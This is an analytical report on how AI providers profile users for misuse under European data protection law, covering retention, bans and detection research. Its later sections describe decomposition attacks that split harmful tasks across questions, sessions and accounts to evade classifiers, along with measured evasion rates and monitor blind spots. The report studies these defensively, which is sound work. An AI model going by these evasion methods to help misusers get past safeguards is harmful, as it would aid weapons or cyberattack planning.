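# User risk profiling for AI misuse prevention under data protection law

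## What is a user risk profile, and which law governs it?

User risk profiling means keeping an assessment of how likely a user is to misuse a service and updating it as the user does more. Companies that run AI models do this to catch people who use the models for weapons research, cyberattacks or planning violence. Online platforms use similar tools to find spammers, fraudsters and adults who groom children. In Europe the practice falls under data protection law, which governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. The main law in the European Union is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The United Kingdom kept a copy of the law when it left the EU and has since amended it.

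The provider is the company that runs an AI model and monitors its use. Misuse means using the model to cause or prepare serious harm, in breach of the provider's rules. Monitoring usually starts with a classifier, which is software that sorts messages or conversations by how likely they are to break a rule. A flag is a record that the classifier or a human reviewer marked something as suspect, and it can attach to a message, a conversation or a whole account. The provider may use flags and other signals to compute a risk score, a number that estimates how likely it is that someone will use the account for misuse. A user's risk profile consists of the flags, scores, reviewers' notes and past sanctions that the provider keeps about that user and updates over time. An enforcement action is a warning, restriction, suspension or ban that follows from a flag or a profile.

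A hypothetical provider runs a chatbot with 10 million accounts. One user is a biologist who asks about viruses, toxins and laboratory methods for work, and a classifier for dangerous pathogens often flags her messages. A reviewer checks each flag and finds ordinary research. Another user is collecting the knowledge he needs to make a weapon. He expects the model to refuse a direct request, so he splits it into smaller questions, asks them weeks apart and gives a plausible reason for each. The classifier flags few of his messages. The biologist therefore looks more dangerous than he does if the provider only counts flags.

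The size of the service also matters. If the classifier wrongly flags one account in a thousand over a year, about 10,000 innocent people will have a flag on file by the end of it. The provider has to decide what to do about them as well as about the collector.

### The four stages of a profiling tool

The most detailed official account of such tools is *Profiling tools for online safety* (2025), guidance published on 30 July 2025 by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). According to its introductory part, *About this guidance*, it applies to any organisation that profiles people for "trust and safety", the industry's term for protecting users from harmful experiences. That seems to include an AI provider that looks for misuse, although the ICO wrote the guidance mainly for "user-to-user" services, where people encounter what other users post, and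 a private conversation with a chatbot does not obviously fit that description. The guidance is under review because Parliament changed the underlying law in June 2025.

The ICO's *What are profiling tools and what personal information processing do they involve?* divides how a profiling tool works into four stages, all of which involve personal information.

In the first stage, input, the service gathers data that it expects to indicate the behaviour it is looking for. This includes content and its metadata, registration details, and observations such as how and from where someone logs in. The data is often about other people too. If the biologist pastes in a colleague's email and asks for a summary, the provider's tool also processes the colleague's words, and the law protects the colleague even if she has never opened an account.

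The next step is analysis, which may use a machine learning model trained on earlier data or a set of hand-written rules. The ICO's example of a rule picks out users who frequently message strangers and then get blocked or ignored, which suggests spamming. A comparable rule at the invented provider might pick out any account with three weapons-related flags in a month. That rule would regularly pick out the biologist but might never pick out the collector.

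The output stage produces an inference, a classification or a prediction about the user. The ICO considers this output likely to be personal information in its own right, because it evaluates an identified user. On this view, data protection law covers the score as well as the conversations used to produce it, even though the user never supplied the score and probably does not know it exists.

In the last stage, the service applies the output to a specific user. It may attach a score to the account, issue a warning, block a feature, add a "strike" or impose a ban. It may also record a decision to do nothing. If the reviewer clears the biologist ten times, those clearances are information about her, and a later reviewer could read them as reassurance or as a sign that her use keeps raising concerns.

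### Snapshots and continuing profiles

A tool can keep its output and update it as new activity comes in, or it can produce a snapshot for a single moment, such as when someone logs in or sends a message, and then delete it. The ICO treats both as profiling if the tool analyses personal information to evaluate the user. Here, "risk profile" means the kind that is kept and updated.

EU regulators define profiling slightly differently. The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018), from the Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data protection authorities, give profiling three elements: the processing is automated in some form, it uses personal data, and it aims to evaluate something personal about someone. Sorting customers by age to get an overall picture of the clientele lacks the third element, since nobody draws a conclusion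 about an individual. In the guidelines' speed camera example, a fine based purely on one camera's evidence is an automated decision but does not necessarily involve profiling. If the authorities monitor a driver's habits over time and set the fine according to whether this is a repeat offence, the decision is based on profiling.

The two accounts are compatible, I think it is fair to read them, only if one asks what the software is judging.

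Profiling involves assessing a person, as a repeat-offender rule does, rather than just measuring an act, as a speed camera does. Counting weapons flags per account is clearly profiling. A classifier that reads one chatbot message and stores nothing about the account is a borderline case, but it handles personal data, so the general data protection rules apply either way.

Adding human review does not necessarily stop a process from being profiling either. The Article 29 Working Party noted that the legal definition covers "any form" of automated processing, so a tool that scores accounts and passes the worst to a reviewer is still profiling. Meaningful human involvement matters under a separate provision, Article 22, which restricts decisions that software makes about people without it.

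### What the GDPR covers

The GDPR defines its key terms in its opening chapter, which Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD) reproduces in *CHAPTER I*. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and an online identifier can make someone identifiable. An account number can therefore be enough to identify a user, even one who signed up under a false name. "Processing" covers almost anything done with data, including storage and erasure, so a provider that keeps an old flag in a database nobody opens is processing it.

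Replacing the name on a profile with a code does not by itself take the profile outside the law. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation. Someone can still link the data to a person by using additional information that the organisation keeps separately. It is harder to say how far the data remain personal when held by a company without that information. The IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026) reports that in September 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, affirmed that pseudonymised data can be personal data under certain circumstances. Two months later the European Commission proposed to narrow the definition of personal data in a reform package called the Digital Omnibus. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed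 in October 2026 to keep the existing definition. The European Parliament had not settled its own position by then, and the existing text still applies.

The law places most of its duties on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. The hypothetical provider decides to look for misuse and chooses the tools, so it is the controller of its risk profiles. A contractor that reviews flags under the provider's instructions would be a processor. The roles are less clear when another business builds a product on the model. The provider may be a processor when it answers that business's prompts, but if it also scans them for its own safety purposes, it looks like a controller for the scanning because it decides why and how to do it.

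The GDPR's exemption for crime prevention does not cover a private company that watches for crime on its own initiative. The exemption applies to "competent authorities", such as the police, when they process data to prevent or investigate crime, and a different EU law governs that processing. Such monitoring does not make a company a competent authority.

The GDPR can apply to a provider based outside the Union, such as one in California. Under Article 3 of the CNPD text, it covers processing in the context of a company's establishment in the Union, wherever the servers are. It also covers a company with no European establishment if the processing relates to offering goods or services, including free ones, to people in the Union, or to monitoring their behaviour there. A foreign company that offers a chatbot to people in France is offering a service in this sense, and watching those users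 for misuse plausibly counts as monitoring too. These rules protect users who are in the Union, whatever their nationality.

### The principles and the impact assessment

The Article 29 Working Party took the position that controllers may still profile people as long as they have a lawful basis (one of the grounds for processing that the GDPR recognises) and meet all of the GDPR's principles. Article 5 lists those principles, and *Data Protection Principles*, from Malta's regulator, the IDPC, sets out their wording.

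Several GDPR principles apply directly to risk profiles. Purpose limitation requires a controller to collect data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. The European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR* gives the example of a bank, which may reuse a client's data to check whether the client qualifies for a better loan but may not share the data with insurers without explicit consent. The invented provider could run into difficulty with this principle if its marketing department wanted to use a misuse score. Data minimisation limits the provider to the data it needs for its stated purpose, and storage limitation allows it to keep data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires.

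The accuracy requirement is hard to apply to predictions, since a risk score of 0.7 is not false just because the user turns out to be harmless. The ICO's *What is automated individual decision making and profiling* acknowledges that profiling yields only an assumption about someone and always carries a margin of error, which the organisation has to weigh against how it uses the result. But a file that lists the biologist's flags and omits the reviewers' findings would be misleading, and the provider would have to take reasonable steps to correct it.

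The remaining principles require processing to be lawful, fair, transparent and secure. Accountability requires the controller to comply and to be able to show that it does. A provider that tells a regulator its profiles are necessary therefore needs evidence.

Much of that evidence belongs in an impact assessment, a written analysis that the controller must complete before starting any processing likely to create a high risk for people's rights. Article 35, in *CHAPTER IV Controller and processor*, requires one in particular for systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, explicitly including profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It also requires one for large-scale processing of data about criminal offences or of special category data, such as health and beliefs, which the GDPR protects more strictly. The controller must describe the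 processing and its purposes, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out the measures that address those risks. If the risk changes, it must review whether its processing still matches the assessment. A provider could argue that losing a chatbot account is not a significant enough effect to meet the first condition. But if it monitors 10 million accounts and records suspicions of serious crime, it would have trouble arguing that it needs no assessment.

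### Who enforces and interprets the law

Each EU member state has an independent supervisory authority that enforces the GDPR and hears complaints. Representatives of these authorities sit on the European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Article 29 Working Party in 2018 and endorsed its profiling guidelines. Such guidelines show how regulators are likely to interpret the law, but the Court of Justice has the final say on its meaning. The ICO notes that the board's guidelines are no longer binding in the UK, though they may still be helpful. The UK and EU texts have also begun to differ. In the current UK version of Article 5, in *CHAPTER II Principles*, the purpose limitation rule now expressly covers data that a controller collects from someone other than the person concerned.

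### The apparent conflict

Each of the collector's questions looks harmless alone, and only a provider that keeps a record of the earlier ones seems able to notice what they amount to together. Prevention therefore seems to require stored records and, with 10 million accounts, software that does much of the assessment. Data protection law restricts both. Article 5 limits what the provider may store and for how long, and Article 22 limits the decisions about people that software may make on its own. These limits can also benefit the biologist, because the same records that would expose the collector also accumulate false alarms about her.

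## What do AI companies record about suspected misuse?

Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT, both keep records of suspected misuse and describe their monitoring in general terms. Readers have to piece together what a real risk profile contains from privacy policies, help pages, developer documentation and enforcement reports. The most exact details in these sources are Anthropic's retention periods.

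### Anthropic's retention periods

When a Claude user deletes a conversation, it disappears from the chat history immediately, and Anthropic deletes it from its own storage within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. For companies that use the model through the developer interface (API), Anthropic by default automatically deletes prompts and the model's answers within 30 days, according to *How long do you store my organization’s data?*.

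Anthropic may keep data longer if its automated safety systems flag a chat as violating its Usage Policy. For both consumers and businesses, it may then keep the conversation for up to two years and the conversation's "trust and safety classification scores" for up to seven. These scores seem to describe conversations rather than people, so they are not necessarily risk scores in the sense used here. But a company with seven years of these scores for one account could easily compute a risk score from them.

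If a classifier flags a biologist's question about a toxin in January 2027, Anthropic could keep the conversation until January 2029 and the classifier's score until January 2034. In the five years between those dates, a reviewer could see that the classifier had rated something the biologist wrote as dangerous, but could not read the question to check whether the rating was right.

An automated flag is enough to start the longer retention periods, even if no person has found that the user broke a rule. Anthropic does not promise to delete the data early if a reviewer clears the user, although the words "up to" allow it to. It can also keep chats for more than two years, because it reserves the right to keep any chat as necessary to combat violations.

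Flagging also affects what Anthropic may use a conversation for. If consumers let Anthropic train its models on their chats, it may keep the data in its training pipelines for up to five years in de-identified form. If they refuse, it may still train on conversations flagged for safety review. In an older version of its *Privacy Policy*, Anthropic said it used such conversations to train its safety classifiers and its "internal generative models". It first separated the text from the user's ID, but it could reconnect the two to enforce its rules against that user. The GDPR still applies to such data because it is pseudonymous, at least in Anthropic's hands.

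The exception for flagged chats seems to have survived later revisions. ConductAtlas, a website that summarises company policies, includes it in its summary of the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists no change to it. It is less clear whether Anthropic still trains internal generative models on those chats. Under the July version, Anthropic may now ask users to confirm their age or identity, which in some cases involves collecting a template of the user's face.

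### How OpenAI handles a suspicious account

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) deals mainly with violence and describes the company's review process. That process could apply to someone who uses ChatGPT to collect knowledge for a weapon.

Automated systems analyse his messages and behaviour. These systems include classifiers, blocklists, reasoning models (language models that work through a problem before answering) and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. OpenAI acknowledges that a pattern like his may show only over a long conversation or across several conversations. It says it has trained ChatGPT to detect subtler warning signs in long conversations, but does not give a detection rate.

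If the systems flag the collector, a trained reviewer assesses the flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and "any relevant patterns of behavior over time". Because the collector spaces his questions weeks apart, the outcome could depend on how far back the reviewer can look, which OpenAI does not specify.

The reviewer may find a violation or a sign that the user might commit violence, escalate the case for a more detailed review, or dismiss or "deprioritize" it as low risk. The most serious cases go to a deeper investigation using structured criteria, and OpenAI may notify the police. The April description contains no rule on how long OpenAI keeps a flag after a reviewer dismisses it. A deprioritized case presumably stays on file in some form, since nobody has decided that the flag was a mistake.

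If OpenAI decides the collector has committed an offence that warrants a ban, it aims to cut off his access immediately. It may also ban his other accounts and try to detect and stop new ones. To do that, it has to keep some information about him after it closes the first account.

OpenAI does not list that information in the April description, but its reports on organised misuse give some idea of what its investigators look at. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a cluster of accounts whose operators wrote in Korean, were active at hours that fit East Asian time zones, and used each account for a different technical task. In another cluster, the email address used to register at least one account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The report attributes several further accounts to a single Russian-speaking malware developer, who kept returning to the same code in different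 conversations. These investigations concerned suspected hackers, some of them possibly working for governments, and OpenAI may do much less for an ordinary banned user. Still, the reports show that a risk profile can draw on language, working hours and contact details as well as on what someone asked.

The collector can appeal, and OpenAI then reviews the case "to confirm the outcome". OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), last updated in May, says only that the company "may" notify a user of the details and reasons for its decision and "may" reassess the decision after an appeal. If the appeal succeeds, OpenAI reverses the action. Whether this process satisfies the GDPR depends partly on how significant the decision is for the user.

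According to the same document, OpenAI considers the severity of the violation and "past or repeat violations" when it chooses a sanction. A warning that the biologist received by mistake and never contested could therefore count against her a year later.

Anthropic's listed reasons for banning a user include repeated violations of its Usage Policy, breaches of its terms of service and creating an account in a country it does not support. Banned users can log in to appeal, delete their account or export their data, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. Anthropic also warns users when it believes their prompts break its rules. For API customers, the warnings depend on the amount of violating activity across the whole account, which may include prompts from thousands of people.

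### Blocking one user of another company's product

Many people use these models without an account at the provider. For example, a laboratory software company might add a chat assistant to its product and send each question to OpenAI through the API. By default, OpenAI then sees only the software company as its customer and has no direct way to tell the product's users apart.

According to the developer documentation for OpenAI's GPT-5 model, as of November 2026, OpenAI sorts requests by risk. If a customer's requests repeatedly reach the high-risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and emails the customer a warning. If the requests continue past a time limit, usually seven days, it cuts off the customer's access to the model. In this example, every laboratory that uses the software could lose the assistant because of one person's requests.

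The `safety_identifier` is a string of characters that stands for one end user. The software company that uses OpenAI's models attaches it to each request, which lets OpenAI act against that person alone. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends making the string by hashing a username or email address. Hashing is a calculation that always turns the same input into the same string but is hard to reverse. For visitors who have not logged in, the company can send a session ID instead. The identifier is optional, but without it OpenAI has little choice but to act against everyone who uses the company's product.

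OpenAI recommends hashing to avoid passing on personal information. Under EU law, however, the hashed string may well still be personal data when OpenAI holds it, because OpenAI can use it, much like an account number, to single out one user's requests and refuse them.

OpenAI may first delay an answer while it runs extra checks. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice about such a check does not by itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation. When OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its rules, it blocks the identifier, and every later GPT-5 request with that identifier fails. The software company can have warnings and deactivation notices sent to its own support or investigation team, so both companies may have a record of the same suspicion.

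In November 2026, OpenAI's documentation still contained the sentence "OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier." OpenAI does not explain there whether the reason is technical or a matter of policy. It lists risky or suspicious biology and chemistry as the current grounds for restricting or blocking identifiers, so a biologist doing legitimate work could run into this problem.

OpenAI's procedure for hacking is more forgiving. *Cybersecurity checks* says OpenAI may temporarily revoke one end user's access after warnings and human review. A customer who thinks OpenAI made a mistake can contact support to restore access before a seven-day period ends. The GPT-5 documentation does not mention human review before a biology block or set an end date for one. The risks from biological weapons may justify a quicker or stricter block, but they do not justify leaving OpenAI unable to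 lift a block it accepts was wrong.

The software company could get around a mistaken block by giving the biologist a new identifier, since nothing in the identifier's format seems to prevent it. But OpenAI asks its customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts and warns that customers can lose all access after repeated violations, so a cautious company would probably keep her blocked.

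### Records about business customers

API customers have more control over retention than consumers do. By default, OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" of API use for up to 30 days, or longer if required by law or reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. The logs can contain prompts, answers and classifier outputs. With OpenAI's approval, customers can have their content excluded from the logs, for example through "zero data retention".

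Even then, some records may remain. The exclusion covers "customer content", and OpenAI describes classifier outputs as metadata derived from that content, so it could keep a flag after the text that caused it is gone. OpenAI also keeps images that its software identifies as possible child sexual abuse material for a person to check. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can notify a customer in writing that, for certain models, it will keep flagged content and let its staff read it.

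In June 2026, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers with zero data retention agreements. No employee could read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open them through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and a log recorded each access and could not be altered by the reviewers. Anthropic automatically deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required longer retention.

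Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use the models on those terms, and Anthropic changed its approach in September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software scans the data for patterns of misuse and sends the flags to the customer, whose staff can review them. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could again use two of the models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with zero data retention.

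OpenAI had previewed a similar arrangement in August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Its software looks for patterns across a customer's interactions. OpenAI's staff learn the type and severity of a suspected risk and can use this information to decide on an enforcement action, but they do not see the conversations. Under both systems, the customer can hold the evidence, which gives its employees some protection from the provider, though perhaps not from their employer.

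### How many accounts do providers ban?

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to the July version of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The January version put the total for the previous six months at 1.45 million.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
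| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |

The number of bans rose almost eightfold, and the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. Anthropic does not explain either change alongside the figures. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025, but this figure is harder to compare because the accompanying text mentions only Usage Policy violations, while later versions also mention breaches of the terms of service and supported-country rules.

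The 11.4 million bans average about 63,000 a day. Spending five minutes on each would take more than 650 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the week. Software probably makes most of these decisions with little human involvement, but Anthropic does not report how many bans a person reviewed.

The figures also do not show how often Anthropic bans accounts by mistake. Applying the 10.6% success rate of appeals to all bans would give about 1.2 million wrongful bans in six months, which is probably far too high, because someone with a genuine complaint has more reason to appeal than someone who runs a hundred fake accounts. But the 42,000 overturned bans may well undercount the mistakes, since some people who lose an account unfairly go elsewhere instead of appealing. To estimate the rate properly, Anthropic would need people to check a random sample of all bans, including those nobody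 appealed.

Anthropic also does not break down its total of banned accounts by reason or country. The total is weak evidence of how much dangerous misuse there is, because an account opened from an unsupported country counts the same as one whose owner asked for help with a nerve agent. Without a breakdown by country, readers cannot tell how many of the banned users could rely on the GDPR.

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and other intermediaries, requires companies to report on how they moderate content. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) provides some European data for May to December 2025, but only for the parts of Claude.ai that fall under that law.

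OpenAI's main transparency page, *Trust & transparency*, does not have a comparable total. For the first half of 2026, it lists government requests for user data and 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation, but no count of banned accounts, appeals or reversals. OpenAI's European figures sort its actions by type of violation, but they are not a count of banned users. OpenAI classes warnings as suspensions, and one piece of content can lead to several actions, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*.

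Mistakes can also affect many accounts at once. IsDown's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), an outage tracker's record of a 5 June incident, describes a fault that "incorrectly suspended" some OpenAI users and affected their subscriptions and credits. OpenAI worked to restore the accounts. The record does not include the number of users affected.

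## Does preventing misuse require remembering users?

A provider could check each message as it arrives, block the dangerous ones and keep nothing about the senders. Some monitoring already comes close to this. On a help page for individual users, OpenAI says it typically responds to problematic content by warning the user or blocking the prompt, and that it may ban accounts in "a very limited set of circumstances". If blocking single prompts stopped nearly all serious misuse, risk profiles would intrude on millions of people for very little benefit, and a provider would struggle to show that it needs the profiles, as the GDPR may require.

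### What one message can hide

The main argument for remembering users is that someone can split a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions, which researchers call a decomposition attack. Such attacks happen in practice, though some reported cases are better evidence than others. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The pattern is easy to see in hindsight, but plenty of gun owners and fireworks buyers could have asked similar questions, and a monitor with his full history might still not have flagged him.

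A hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 gives a stronger reason to remember users. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against thirty targets and split the work into small tasks that looked like defensive security. Anthropic identified the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions, which it could not have done without keeping some record of them.

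OpenAI plans for the same kind of threat. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a model released in September, says that someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, so the company worries less about one bad answer getting through than about persistent probing. For hacking, OpenAI assesses whole campaigns, because a user can combine steps that are each permissible.

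Intent may also become clear only over time. A question about where someone works is ordinary unless the user threatened that person last week. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT uses when someone may be at risk of suicide or of harming others. OpenAI keeps them for a limited, unspecified time. In its internal tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so 52% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 91%. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which suggests some contained mistakes. As of May 2026, OpenAI was not using the notes for biology or hacking.

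Repeat offenders are the simplest case, because a provider cannot keep a banned user out without some record of the ban. But this justifies keeping a record only of people the provider has already caught, not a profile of everyone else.

### Testing detectors with and without a history

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested splitting up tasks on questions where a strong model's help would matter. They generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept those that strong models could answer, that safety-trained models refused and that weaker downloadable models usually got wrong. This left 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity. A weak model without safeguards then divided each biology question into innocent-looking parts, sent them to a stronger model and combined the answers. With GPT-5 as the stronger model, the share of correct answers rose from 1.3% when the questions were asked directly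 to 50.6% when they were split. The questions were multiple choice, so guessing accounts for some of the 50.6%.

The researchers then tested whether software could spot the parts. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Llama Guard, a ready-made safety classifier, scored 0.60 on single prompts, and training it on examples of the same attack raised this to 0.76. The harmless prompts were also fragments of questions about hazardous subjects, but questions that models don't refuse. The detector therefore had to distinguish a misuser from someone like the biologist, which is much harder than distinguishing a misuser from someone who wants a recipe.

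The researchers then gave the detectors each simulated user's history of 10 to 400 prompts. The software kept the 30 most suspicious, and a language model read them together to judge the user. The AUC of the larger model, Llama-3-70B, rose from 0.71 to 0.86, while that of the trained Llama Guard rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. A history therefore seems to help mainly when the model can infer how the prompts are related. Precision, the share of flagged users who are misusers, still fell for every detector when attackers mixed in many harmless prompts.

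In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models the parts of two harmful tasks in a single prompt, over several turns of one conversation, or in separate conversations. Across 1,080 runs, the average success rate was 18.7% with a single prompt, 26% over several turns, and 37.4% in separate conversations. A run counted as a success if it earned at least half of the points on a checklist. For two of the models, splitting the task made no meaningful difference.

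They then compared detectors on 336 scenarios. Judging each session alone found 44.6% of the attacks, and reading the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions found 72.0%. Their own method, Magnet, found 75.0%. It uses expert-written lists of the components that each kind of attack requires. A language model marks which components the assistant supplied in each session, and the software then combines the marks for each user and flags anyone who has collected a large enough share of a list.

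Magnet ignores the reasons users give, because anyone can claim to be a student. As a result, a real biologist gets no credit for being one. The marks also never expire, so someone who studies toxins for five years could gradually fill in the list without doing anything wrong.

The memory can be small. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), a store of 50 selected items was the only option tested that kept finding attacks both when harmless material diluted the evidence and when rewording made each session look innocent. But software still has to examine everything once to choose what to keep, and it can discard a fragment that becomes important later.

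Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, avoid that early choice. When a new question arrives, their software searches earlier questions for any that might serve the same hidden goal, even if the topics look different, and a safety classifier judges the new and earlier questions together. This requires the provider to keep questions that gave no reason for suspicion at the time. They also found that, within two families of models, larger models could give more useful help with split-up harmful tasks, so the problem may grow as models improve.

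Timing remains a weakness. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts. Their own monitors reached an AUC of 0.95 on tasks split into pieces, but every monitor was poor at locating where such a task turned harmful. If the alarm comes after the provider has supplied the last piece, the provider can still ban the user, but it is too late to prevent much of the misuse.

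### What happens among 10 million accounts

All three detectors had a precision of around 95% on Isak and Dressman's balanced test set. Misusers make up a much smaller share of users on a real service, so precision would be much lower there.

Suppose that 100 of the hypothetical provider's 10 million accounts belong to misusers and 2,000 belong to biologists. In each period, the classifier has a 95% chance of flagging each misuser, a 50% chance of flagging each biologist and a 0.09% chance of flagging each other user. The provider can act on a single flag, or remember it and wait to see whether the account gets another in the next period. If the two periods are independent for each user, the chance of a flag in both is the square of the chance of a flag in one.

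| Group | Accounts | Flagged in one period | Flagged in both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers | 100 | 95 | 90 |
| Biologists | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Everyone else | 9,997,900 | about 9,000 | about 8 |
| All flagged accounts | | about 10,100 | about 600 |
| Precision | | 0.9% | 15% |

A provider that banned people on the first flag would ban more than 100 innocent users for every misuser. Waiting for a second flag would reduce this to between five and six, and reviewers would have about 600 files to read instead of 10,100. But the provider would also miss five misusers and give the other 90 more time to continue their misuse.

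The result would be far better if the classifier's mistakes fell on innocent users at random. Each innocent user would then have about a 0.1% chance of a flag in each period, only about ten would get two, and precision would be about 90%. The biologists account for nearly all of the difference, because their routine work keeps triggering flags, while an ordinary user's flag is usually an accident and seldom happens twice. Biologists make up a tenth of the innocent people on the list after one flag and 98% after two.

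Requiring still more flags improves precision slowly. With five, the provider would catch 77 misusers and 63 biologists, a precision of 55%. Even that may be too optimistic, because the 50% figure could mean that half of the biologists work on dangerous pathogens and get a flag every time, while the other half never do. In that case, requiring a second flag clears none of the 1,000 biologists, and precision stays at about 8% however long the provider waits.

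These experts may be hindered even without a ban. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refuses a broader range of risky hacking requests from accounts that the company considers higher risk, and the extra safety checks can slow or stop legitimate work. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in the system card and offers verified researchers separate access. That access also depends on remembering users, but it helps the biologist, because without a record that a reviewer had cleared her, she would have to go through the same review every time.

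The example also uses an optimistic detection rate for misusers. The classifier might flag someone as careful as the collector in only 20% of periods. A rule that requires two flags would then catch 4% of people like him, compared with 20% for a rule that requires one. Requiring two flags reduces false alarms but makes careful misusers harder to catch. To catch them, the provider has to look at the content of several conversations together, as the history-aware detectors do.

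### Where account memory fails

All of these calculations assume that one person uses one account. Suppose three accounts each ask for one component of something dangerous. They may belong to three strangers with ordinary reasons, or to one person who will combine the answers. If the requests, times and account details are identical in both cases, any monitor that relies only on them must treat both cases the same way. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved this formally in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, so a better classifier would not solve the problem.

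They also tested ten policies on 91 tasks and 11,393 legitimate requests for the same components. They allowed each policy to refuse at most 1% of those legitimate requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. No policy reliably stopped the attacks within both limits. One policy had perfect information about what each request supplied, but it could stop every attack only by refusing about 22% of the legitimate requests for the same components. Like the biologist, the people making those requests would be refused, even though this policy makes no mistakes about what they are asking for.

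Account age can help a little, because a provider can be more suspicious of new accounts if legitimate experts keep long-standing ones. In the most favourable case that Sun and colleagues analysed, this approach stopped attackers who had one attempt while refusing about 0.8% of legitimate requests. But attackers succeeded 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. The tasks were synthetic hacking exercises, and public data do not show how often people combine answers from separate accounts in real life.

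A provider can try to connect the accounts by comparing their activity. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that groups similar activity from different accounts and uses a language model to review a group once enough suspicion has built up. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of campaigns and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 55% at the same error rate. If each of the provider's 10 million users had one harmless conversation, the monitor would wrongly refuse something in about 147,000 of them. The method also combines the records of people who may have nothing to do with each other.

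Each company also sees only what users ask its own models. The collector could put some of his questions to Claude and the rest to ChatGPT, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would see the whole pattern unless they shared records about him.

Downloadable models weaken the case for memory further, because people can run them on their own computers with no provider watching. Of 1,227 questions in the 2025 experiment's set that a safety-trained model refused, only the 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity ones were too hard for two downloadable models. Remembering who asked the others would have prevented little, since the user could have got the answers from a downloadable model.

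Still, a hosted model can add a lot on harder tasks. In the 2026 experiment by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, the downloadable model gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of difficult hacking exercises in a standard set-up. It solved 37% to 40% when it could hand parts of the work to GPT-5.2, although a better set-up may explain some of the improvement. The requests to GPT-5.2 would have been worth monitoring. But downloadable models keep improving, so a provider that relies on this argument has to keep checking which dangerous tasks still require its model.

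Sometimes blocking the single request is enough. A request for sexual images of a child is unacceptable whatever the user asked before, and OpenAI checks individual prompts for such requests, while also using classifiers that consider context. For biology, single-request blocking has improved but still misses some requests. According to the system card, the non-profit SecureBio found that GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who sent ten such requests would still get an answer to one or two of them on average, though not every answer would be dangerous. A count of recent refusals would let the provider notice the repeated attempts.

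### Which threats need memory, and for how long?

A provider can detect openly harmful requests without a user's history, and if it reliably blocks them, it prevents that harm. It needs a record afterwards only if it wants to stop the person from trying again. To enforce a ban, it must keep a record for as long as the ban lasts, but only of banned users.

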